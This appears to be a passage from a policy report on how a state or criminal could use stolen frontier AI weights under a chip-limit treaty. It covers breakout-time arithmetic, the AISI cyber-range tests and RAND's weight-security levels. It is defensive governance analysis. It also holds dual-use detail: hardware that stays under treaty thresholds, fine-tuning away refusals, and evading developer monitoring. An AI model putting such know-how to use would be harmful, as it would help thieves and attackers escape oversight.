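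A chip can only work quickly with weights that are in the memory attached to it. The memory a model takes up is

$$M = P \times b$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $b$ is the number of bytes that store each one. One byte, or 8 bits, is common. Storing the weights more coarsely, for instance at 4 bits each, saves memory but can make the model's answers worse.

The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in late October 2026. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion weights, so it needs about 1.05 terabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, hold 1.28 terabytes, which leaves 230 gigabytes to spare. The two servers that a thief can keep unregistered under the MIRI draft could therefore run a model of this size.

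At 4 bits, the weights should take up 525 gigabytes, but *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the actual file is about 610. The file is larger because 4-bit formats add scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. *Mistral Large 4* (Lautier) reports that Mistral asks for four Nvidia B200s to run this version. The B200 is newer than the H100 and a little over twice as fast, so four of them count as about nine H100-equivalents. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips of the B200's generation, roughly a thousand times as many.

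Volunteers have compressed the file further, to about 300 gigabytes. Spider's Web reported that Hugging Face had confirmed the model runs on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Lautier notes that nobody has publicly measured how much the heavy compression reduces quality.

A frontier model could be much larger than Mistral Large 4, but size is a poor guide to capability. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware) compares a preview of Large 4 with Chinese models that anyone can download. The preview scored 38 on a general index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with less than a third as many weights, and Kimi K3 scored 44 with 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi K3 would need at least 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, which is more than sixteen H100s have. But the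 threshold counts only a cluster's speed, not its memory, so a thief might still be able to run a model that large without exceeding it.

### A limit on speed is not a limit on memory

Scher and colleagues deliberately chose to measure chips by speed, in operations per second. They write that other properties, such as fast memory, are important in training but matter less. Speed is a sensible measure for their aim, which was to make a prohibited training run infeasibly slow on unregistered hardware. Inference, however, depends much more on how much memory the chips have and how fast they can read it.

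The Nvidia H20 shows how far apart these measures can be. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market, to comply with American export rules that limited chip speed. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about 15% of an H100's speed, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads from it at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The MIRI draft sets the limit for an unregistered cluster at 15,840 trillion operations per second, so the number of H20s that a thief could own is

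$$\frac{15{,}840}{148} \approx 107$$

Together, 107 H20s have 10.3 terabytes of memory, eight times as much as sixteen H100s. The thief could put them in one room and link them with fast cables, since the group stays just under the limit. The table shows how many chips it takes to hold models of different sizes at 8 bits per parameter, with almost no memory left for anything else.

| Model | Weights | H100s | H20s | Those H20s in H100-equivalents |
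|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 14 | 11 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 21 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 36 | 30 | 4.5 |
| A hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | 126 | 105 | 15.7 |

A frontier model would need more than ten trillion weights to be too large for an unregistered group of H20s, and even more if it were stored at 4 bits. Lowering the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, as Scher and colleagues say may become necessary, would still allow 53 H20s with a total of 5 terabytes of memory. Drafters could count memory as well as speed, which would cover much of what buyers pay for, because memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

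### How many agents the thief could run

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for instance by writing commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Many agents can run on the same set of weights at once.

A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read weights from memory for every token. Large 4 has a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes 128 specialised parts, of which four work at each step alongside one that is always active. This comes to about 52 billion weights per token. Each weight takes about two operations, so at their full rated speed sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for roughly 150,000 tokens per second. (Long texts require extra arithmetic, in some designs more than ten times as much.)

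Memory allows far fewer. When dozens of agents are writing at once, they need different experts, and the chips end up reading nearly everything in memory to give each agent one more token. For an H100 with a full memory, this takes

$$\frac{80\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.024\ \text{seconds}$$

so each agent gets about 42 tokens per second at best. The H20 has more memory but also reads faster, and the result is the same. Real systems fall short of this. Spider's Web put the speed on the Apple computer at about 15 tokens per second, while the computer's memory is fast enough for about 55 with the smallest file, or 44 with a somewhat larger one. If a thief's cluster also reaches about a third of its ceiling, each agent writes 14 tokens per second. That is about ten words, much faster than a person types.

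The number of agents that can run at once depends on how much memory is left after the weights are loaded. Each agent needs some of it to store data on everything it has read and written so far. The amount per token varies several-fold between model designs. At 100 kilobytes per token, an agent working with 100,000 tokens of code and logs needs 10 gigabytes. The last column below compares the number of agents with the roughly 30,000 that were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

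| Cluster | Weights stored at | Memory left | Agents at once | Share of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 8 bits | 230 GB | 23 | 0.08% |
| 16 H100s | 4 bits | 670 GB | 67 | 0.2% |
| 107 H20s | 8 bits | 9,220 GB | 922 | 3% |

These are rough numbers for a model of Large 4's size. A larger model would leave less room. The 67 agents might also work less well than the 23, because Mistral found that the 4-bit version of its previous large model did worse on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. On the H20s, the extra arithmetic for long texts could become the bottleneck and cut each agent's speed to perhaps a third. But agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish, and the thief could move a waiting agent's notes to ordinary memory and run another agent in its place.

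The thief's agents might be no slower than Anthropic's. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. At 14 tokens per second, one of the thief's agents could write about 1,100 tokens in that time. Anthropic also screens each action before an agent carries it out, which the thief would not have to do.

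### A few copies and a large bill

These results are fairly reassuring for defenders of chip limits. Even with the H20s, the thief has about 3% as many agents as one company uses internally, and that company also serves customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies. A government that wanted to automate its factories, its administration or the planning of a war would need roughly that many. Under chip controls, it could not run them, however many times it stole the weights.

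The reply is stronger if each task needs more computing to get good results. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a scenario in which developers stop gaining much from larger training runs and instead improve their systems by using 100 times as much inference. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies. Inference would become the main expense, and a thief would have to pay for all of it, so stealing the weights would save little. The 922 agents in the estimates above would do only as much work as about nine did before, and the 23 agents together would do about a quarter of the work one did before. Spare capacity is also scarce. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

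Ord states the conclusion cautiously. In an earlier version of his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that the shift lowers the importance of securing weights, but by October he had changed this to "somewhat lower". The argument also assumes that developers use the extra computing when customers run the model. Ord considers the alternative that they use it during development, by letting a model think for a long time and then training on the results. In that case, the improvement is in the weights, so a thief gets it without doing the computing that produced it.

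Extra inference can also help a thief who has an older or weaker model. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training would, although the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. This is expensive across a million tasks, but someone with a single important task may be able to afford it. Ord makes an exception for this case, giving the example of a person seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon, who needs high performance only a few times.

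The reply holds up well if the thief wants to run an economy, but less well if the thief wants to break into computer networks, because a single success can be enough.

### Breaking into a hardened network

The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In spring 2026 it used a range called The Last Ones, where models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But the network was weakly defended, and AISI cautioned that the results did not show how models would do against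 defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (May 2026).

On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research domains. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier range, it has no planted attack route. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's domains, and they had to recover the administrator's password hash for the research domain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools.

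OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved the test in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

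For a thief, 73.1 million tokens is not a lot. With a model the size of Mistral Large 4, the 23 agents on sixteen H100s would together write that many in just over two and a half days. In practice, an agent mostly reads, which is much cheaper than writing. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens its model writes, $0.70 for those it reads, and $0.07 for those it has already read recently. GPT-6.2 Astra may be far larger than Large 4, in which case the thief would need the H20s or more. But even if every attack took 100 times as much inference, the median cost would be $16,800, which any intelligence service could afford.

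The test lacked some protections that real companies have. The simulated network had no human defenders to notice an intruder, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test did not measure how much better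 the models would do with a skilled human guiding them, and a state that can steal a frontier model presumably employs such people.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its results reflect what a thief could do better than what an ordinary customer could do. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards in place, the model scored 0% on an exercise in finding and exploiting software flaws because it declined the tasks, while Mistral's open model scored 82%. A thief with a private copy avoids the company's monitoring and can fine-tune away much of the model's tendency to refuse, which makes the weights considerably more useful to an attacker than a subscription to the same model.

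The developer and its customers can look for weaknesses by running the same model on far more chips than a thief can. That helps defenders if they also fix what they find. Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, but many will not manage that, and a thief can target those. The thief might also target another AI laboratory, whose research network probably holds the next model's weights.

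### Speeding up AI research

A stolen model could also help its new owner build better ones, since models have become good at parts of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task models can handle, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. These abilities could help someone trying to catch up with published research.

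Anthropic, a leading laboratory, does more with its models. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work. None of the work is fully autonomous, so a thief would still need researchers.

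So far, this help does not seem to have doubled the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would require about ten times the fourfold productivity boost it observed, which would be like having staff who work 40 times faster. Redwood, which does research on AI safety, strongly disagrees and guesses that staff working about five times faster would be enough. If Redwood is right, a real fourfold boost would come close to doubling progress, but Redwood is not convinced that the measurements of the boost are credible.

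Either way, a thief with an unregistered cluster would struggle to repeat what Anthropic does. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the thief's agents already occupy the chips. With sixteen H100s, the thief would have to switch off some of the 23 agents to run any experiment. The argument that a shortage of chips would limit the thief is convincing here, at least as long as AI research depends on large experiments. It would be weaker if the stolen model found improvements that a small cluster could test, or if the thief took the ideas to a laboratory that already had plenty of registered chips.

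## How theft shortens breakout time

A thief who wants to improve a stolen model, rather than just run it, needs enough chips and enough time to use them before other governments intervene. Arms controllers developed the idea of breakout time for uranium, and most of the calculation carries over to AI.

### Uranium and the Iran deal

Breakout time usually means how long a state would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges raise the uranium-235 share by spinning uranium in gas form.

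In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet published shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calculated how long Iran would need to make enough uranium for one weapon. A weapon takes about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges did up to one unit per year, so the 9,000 then running would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months.

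The deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 of these centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Dividing 5,000 by 5,060 gives almost exactly one year, which was the American goal. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on President Obama's National Security Council, later explained that a year would give other countries enough time to organise a response.

Iran could also have started from uranium it had already enriched to 3.5%. Heinonen calculated that this would have cut the six to seven months to three, with the same centrifuges. The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later accumulated uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week".

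A stolen model is like partly enriched uranium, because most of the work has already been done. An AI agreement that counts chips but not model weights is like a nuclear deal that limits Iran's centrifuges but not its uranium stockpile.

### The calculation for AI

The time to enrich uranium is the remaining work divided by the rate at which the centrifuges do it. For an AI model, the equivalent is

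$$T_{\text{breakout}} = T_{\text{prep}} + \frac{C_{\text{left}}}{N \times s \times u}$$

Here $C_{\text{left}}$ is the FLOP that the violator still has to perform. As before, $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is their speed, and $u$ is the share of that speed that the engineers achieve. $T_{\text{prep}}$ is the time the violator needs to collect and install chips and assemble code, data and staff before training can start. Stealing weights lowers $C_{\text{left}}$, which leaves the other parties less time to detect the violation and respond.

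AI has no counterpart to the 27 kilograms. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Anyone who calculates a breakout time for AI has to assume a target, and changing the target can change the result from days to years.

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 does about twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers, and that engineers achieve half of this speed. Under these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, each H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, about 73 days to reach $10^{23}$ (the MIRI draft's limit for post-training) and two years to reach $10^{24}$ (its limit for new models). An unregistered cluster is therefore poorly suited to training a prohibited model from scratch, but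 it could push a stolen one past the post-training limit in two and a half months.

### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100s. That is about one for every 2,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Suppose also that the model the state wants took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. This is an assumption too, since public data on the training of leading models is scarce. It is a hundred times the figure that Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Training such a model from scratch would take the hidden cluster

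$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 5.05 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 585\ \text{days}$$

If the state instead steals the weights and needs $10^{25}$ FLOP of post-training to add the capabilities it wants, the same cluster would finish in about 12 days. The table shows how this time changes with the amount of post-training and the size of the cluster, excluding preparation.

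| FLOP still needed | Share of the original training | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 0.02% | 73 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.2% | 2 years | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| $10^{25}$ | 2% | 20 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| $10^{26}$ | 20% | 200 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ (from scratch) | 100% | 1,000 years | 16 years | 585 days |

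There is little evidence about which row is realistic. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and V3's at $3 \times 10^{24}$, which implies that post-training was a quarter of R1's total. But these figures are rounded, and the true share could be close to zero or above 40%. A quarter of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take the hidden cluster 146 days, so the theft would save about 440 days rather than 573. A thief might need much less compute than that, because the stolen model normally includes the developer's post-training.

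The chips may also run more slowly than the formula assumes. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the time writing out its attempts, so memory becomes the bottleneck. If the engineers achieved only 10% of the rated speed, the 12 days would become 58.

By the same formula, inspectors could guarantee a breakout time of one year, as in the Iran deal, only if they could find any hidden cluster of more than about 16,000 H100s. That assumes the violator starts from scratch. If the violator has stolen weights and needs $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold falls to about 320 H100s. Scher and colleagues are already unsure whether a search would find a cluster of 1,000 chips.

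The 585 days are the right comparison only for a state that has no similar model of its own. A government with a leading laboratory on its territory could seize a model that predates the agreement and post-train it on hidden chips in the same 12 days, without stealing anything from abroad. Theft would save such a state only the work needed to bring its own best model up to the level of the stolen one. Better laboratory security would therefore lengthen breakout times most for countries that are far behind.

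### How fast governments would have to act

In his Washington Institute fact sheet, Heinonen judged a breakout time by comparing it with the time needed to detect a violation and act on it. If Iran had broken the deal openly, inspectors would have noticed within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would have needed another week or two to take a formal step. If Iran had tried to hide the violation, analyzing environmental samples would have taken at least two months, and a second round at least another month. The 12-day run would have ended long before the first laboratory results arrived.

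The draft by Scher and colleagues sets much shorter deadlines. An accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site. These steps take about six days, which leaves six more to notice the cluster, hold the council's deliberations, carry out the inspection and stop the run. A party can skip the complaint and request an inspection at once, and in an emergency the draft allows sabotage or force without trying sanctions first. But governments would need to be very sure of their evidence to bomb a building within a week, and either leading member can veto the inspection that might provide that evidence.

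A leak also makes the draft's timetable for finding chips too slow. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues plan to have clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These dates closely match the time a cluster of each size needs to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. The schedule works well against someone who starts from scratch, but someone with a copy of a leading model only needs to exceed the post-training limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP, which takes a tenth of the time. The owner of 100 hidden H100s could finish a run of that size in 12 days, almost three months before the authorities expected to find the chips.

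### What the weights leave out

Besides the weights, a developer has training code, data, reinforcement learning tasks, notes on failed experiments, and staff who understand all of this. A thief who lacks these may be unable to improve the model quickly, however many chips are available.

Nuclear breakout estimates also leave out know-how. The Arms Control Association stresses that they end with a quantity of uranium, not a working weapon. Iran would still have had to make a metal core, assemble it with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile, which would have taken several months or longer. American intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that Iran needed a year for the steps other than producing the uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service, they still put the total at about one year because Iran could do both kinds of work in parallel.

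A thief's preparations can overlap in the same way. A government can hire engineers, write training code and practise on models that anyone may download while its hackers are still trying to get into the laboratory. Missing know-how then delays the breakout only by the work that remains when the weights arrive. If that work takes six months, and a violator without the weights would need the same preparation, the breakout time is 192 days with theft and 765 without it. Theft then cuts the time to a quarter, rather than to the fiftieth it would be if neither needed those six months.

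The objection is strongest against criminal groups. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Criminals would struggle to recruit any of them. A state with its own AI companies would have much less trouble finding skilled researchers. DeepSeek listed 199 authors on its paper about V3, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI listed 168 on its paper about Kimi K2. Post-training an existing model is also a much more common skill than building one from scratch, as the many adaptations of Qwen show. Those adaptations, however, need far less than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

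Know-how also remains after a violation ends. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the 2015 restrictions would have left Iran with a breakout time of less than a year, because it had since learned to operate better centrifuges. Likewise, a team that has post-trained one stolen model will need less preparation for the next, even if inspectors find and delete the first.

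The last steps are easier for an AI thief than for a bomb-maker in two respects. A state that wants several nuclear weapons has to enrich more uranium for each, which the Arms Control Association expects to lengthen a realistic breakout. By contrast, running a second copy of a model takes more chips but no more training. The thief can also test an improved model inside the hidden cluster, whereas other countries would very likely detect a nuclear test.

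### Research by the stolen model

The thief could also use the stolen model to develop better training methods, which would lower $C_{\text{left}}$ again. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to automate much of AI development could compensate for hardware limits by finding more efficient algorithms. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, by itself reduced the operations needed for a given result 7.2-fold. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 585-day run to 81 days.

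But research takes time, and it uses the same chips. If it occupies the whole cluster for $t_R$ days and then divides the remaining FLOP by $k$, the thief finishes sooner only if

$$t_R < \frac{C_{\text{left}}}{N \times s \times u}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Halving the FLOP needed saves about 292 days on the 585-day run and six days on the 12-day run, so the research to achieve it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it saves. Faster training is therefore most useful to someone who has not stolen the weights. A thief would gain more from methods that produce a better model with the same $10^{25}$ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues caution that such advances in fine-tuning might come with little warning.

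### Stolen weights in a race and in a freeze

Weights lose value as other developers train better models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In a race with that gap, a Chinese thief who copied the best American model would gain about half a year. By then, Chinese companies would have trained an equally good model, and American companies would have a better one. The thief could keep the advantage only by stealing again, risking discovery each time.

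If an agreement freezes training, no legal successor replaces the best model, so a stolen copy of it is still a copy of the best model five years later. This makes the last months before the freeze, when inspectors are also not yet in place, an especially good time to steal. The copy does lose value for some purposes, because defenders know which model they face and can spend years using their own copy to find and repair the weaknesses it would exploit.

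In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan presents a model that can be used to compare the two cases. It describes a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real countries. If the follower cheats from the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month gap because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, and it has fewer of them left to learn from as the gap closes.

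The computing power available to both countries doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts to cheat after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. A response that takes ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

In this model, a theft brings the follower straight to the leader's level, so the remaining catch-up time drops to zero whenever it happens. The theft's value is the time it saves the follower, which falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. A stolen model loses value much more slowly here than in a race, where a two-year-old copy would be a year and a half behind the follower's own models.

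The consequences for the agreement depend on how far ahead the follower must get. If passing the frozen leader is enough to be decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a cheater that starts level with it, as Gan shows for two equal countries. If the cheater needs a substantial lead, its shortage of computing matters again. At the same level of capability, the follower in the scenario advances at about 13% of the leader's full speed. By Gan's equations, it would then need about 37 months to make the progress the leader could have made in 12, which is longer than the 36-month pause. If it started after two years, it would still need more than 18 months.

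This is good evidence that scarce chips restrain a thief, though it comes from an illustrative model. The restraint lasts only while chips stay scarce. The follower speeds up during the pause only because its computing power grows, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader would not have the 13% handicap. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the Executive Council to limit yearly production of AI chips, so that no party can build up the capacity for a rapid breakout.

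Secrecy also slows the follower in the scenario. If the leader's advances reach the follower at half the rate, the catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents hardware restrictions, raises it only to 13.3 months. Gan does not include the cost of either measure, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better investment.

### Destroying the chips

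Governments could make breakout much slower by getting rid of the hardware. Scher and colleagues write that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. Other countries would then have plenty of time to intervene, even if that country already had the weights.

They decided against requiring the chips to be destroyed. They think governments can track chips and verify their use, and they are optimistic that good verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, would stop a rogue state. They also want to preserve existing AI services, which could not run without the chips, and conclude that a longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing them. A theft weakens this reasoning, which relies on tracking nearly all the chips, because a few hundred missing chips matter much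 more once a violator has the weights.

Destroying chips would not solve the problem of missing ones either. The decade applies only to countries that really have no chips left. A state that had kept 10,000 H100s in a hidden bunker could still post-train a stolen model in 12 days, and the other parties would no longer have chips to respond with. In Gan's model, the threat that the other side will restart its own development discourages cheating. A country that had scrapped its data centres could not carry out this threat for years, and would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force.

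Scher and colleagues also mention less drastic options, mainly to deter countries from leaving the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either option would leave a party with fewer chips to use in an open breakout, but would not affect older chips that a government had never declared.

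## How often frontier capabilities have leaked

A successful theft of a frontier model may let the thief do in weeks work that takes others years. Very few thefts of weights have become public, so the view that laboratories are insecure rests mainly on expert judgment. Capabilities also leak without a break-in, because rivals train on models' answers and some developers publish the weights themselves.

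### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate goes back to RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

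| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying weights difficult, two independent layers of security |
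| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from national security agencies. One obstacle is that customers expect to reach a model over the internet at any hour, so its developer cannot simply keep the weights on computers with no network connection.

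The difference between the top two levels matters for a treaty. The attackers at SL4 can carry out operations of that quality more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers attacks on the handful of targets that a leading state wants most. If an agreement froze development, the best existing model would probably be one of those targets.

The experts agreed on the requirements for the lower levels but not for the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The levels are therefore useful as a vocabulary, but they don't measure how likely a theft is.

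When RAND considers attacks by states, it mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies will have a much harder time defending themselves if their own country's intelligence services use state power against them at home. A party to a treaty could use that power to order a domestic company to hand over a model.

### What developers say they can resist

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protecting model weights as a common element of twelve developers' safety policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But a company that promises to protect its weights may not be able to stop every attacker.

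Until May 2025, Anthropic protected its models against opportunistic theft. With Claude Opus 4 it moved to a stricter standard, ASL-3, which Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The company's policy at the time treated state programmes that specifically targeted it as out of scope. This level of protection corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3.

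In its report on the new standard, Anthropic listed controls on the software employees can run, a requirement for a second person to authorise certain actions, and limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. The data limits slow theft because model files are large. At 10 megabits per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take nine days instead of two hours. Compressing the file to 300 gigabytes would still leave a thief needing almost three days, during which the company might notice. Anthropic expected that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

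By October 2026, Anthropic's aims had not changed much. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company says it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. "Most attackers" may well not include the states whose theft would matter most to a treaty.

In May, Anthropic doubted it could move its work to isolated networks within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had not concentrated on the physical security these would need. Its deadline for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals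 by then, but if the security work takes until July, the weights most worth stealing may exist several months before the defences are ready.

Attackers have also improved since RAND drew up its groups. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network for a median cost of $168, did not exist in 2024. A criminal gang with a model that good might now carry out operations that RAND expected only from states.

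### Weights that have leaked

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

| Date | Model | Route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | Meta gave copies to approved researchers, and somebody posted one online | Anyone could download it, and within days hobbyists were running small versions on laptops |
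| January 2024 | A Mistral model | An employee of a customer with early access posted a copy | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, and the copy stayed in circulation |

In both cases, the copy came from someone outside the company with legitimate access, so nobody had to break into the developer's servers. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by not giving copies to outsiders. Neither company treated the weights as a dangerous secret, and both published the weights of later models.

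OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. This was the best-known accident of the year, and it shows that a company can lose secrets without any attacker. The code showed competitors how Anthropic builds a product around its model, but it did not include the model's weights, so they could not run Claude with it.

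### No confirmed theft by a state

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, though states are interested in doing so. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models at AI laboratories and other organizations. The security company Proofpoint described a separate campaign, running since at least April 2025, in which a China-aligned group tried to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms.

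The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. Advanced attackers usually stay in a network undetected for years, and several leading AI companies are not much older than that.

Suppose that one theft in ten becomes public. The chance that $n$ thefts all stay secret is then

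$$P(\text{silence}) = (1 - 0.1)^n$$

which is 59% for five thefts and 4% for thirty. On this assumption, the silence is good evidence against dozens of thefts but says little about a handful, and one successful theft is enough to give a state the model.

The lack of reported thefts is more informative about criminals and activists, because they would often want to sell or publish what they stole, and a frontier model on a public website would be hard to miss. The lack of reports also suggests that no government is openly running a stolen model on a large scale.

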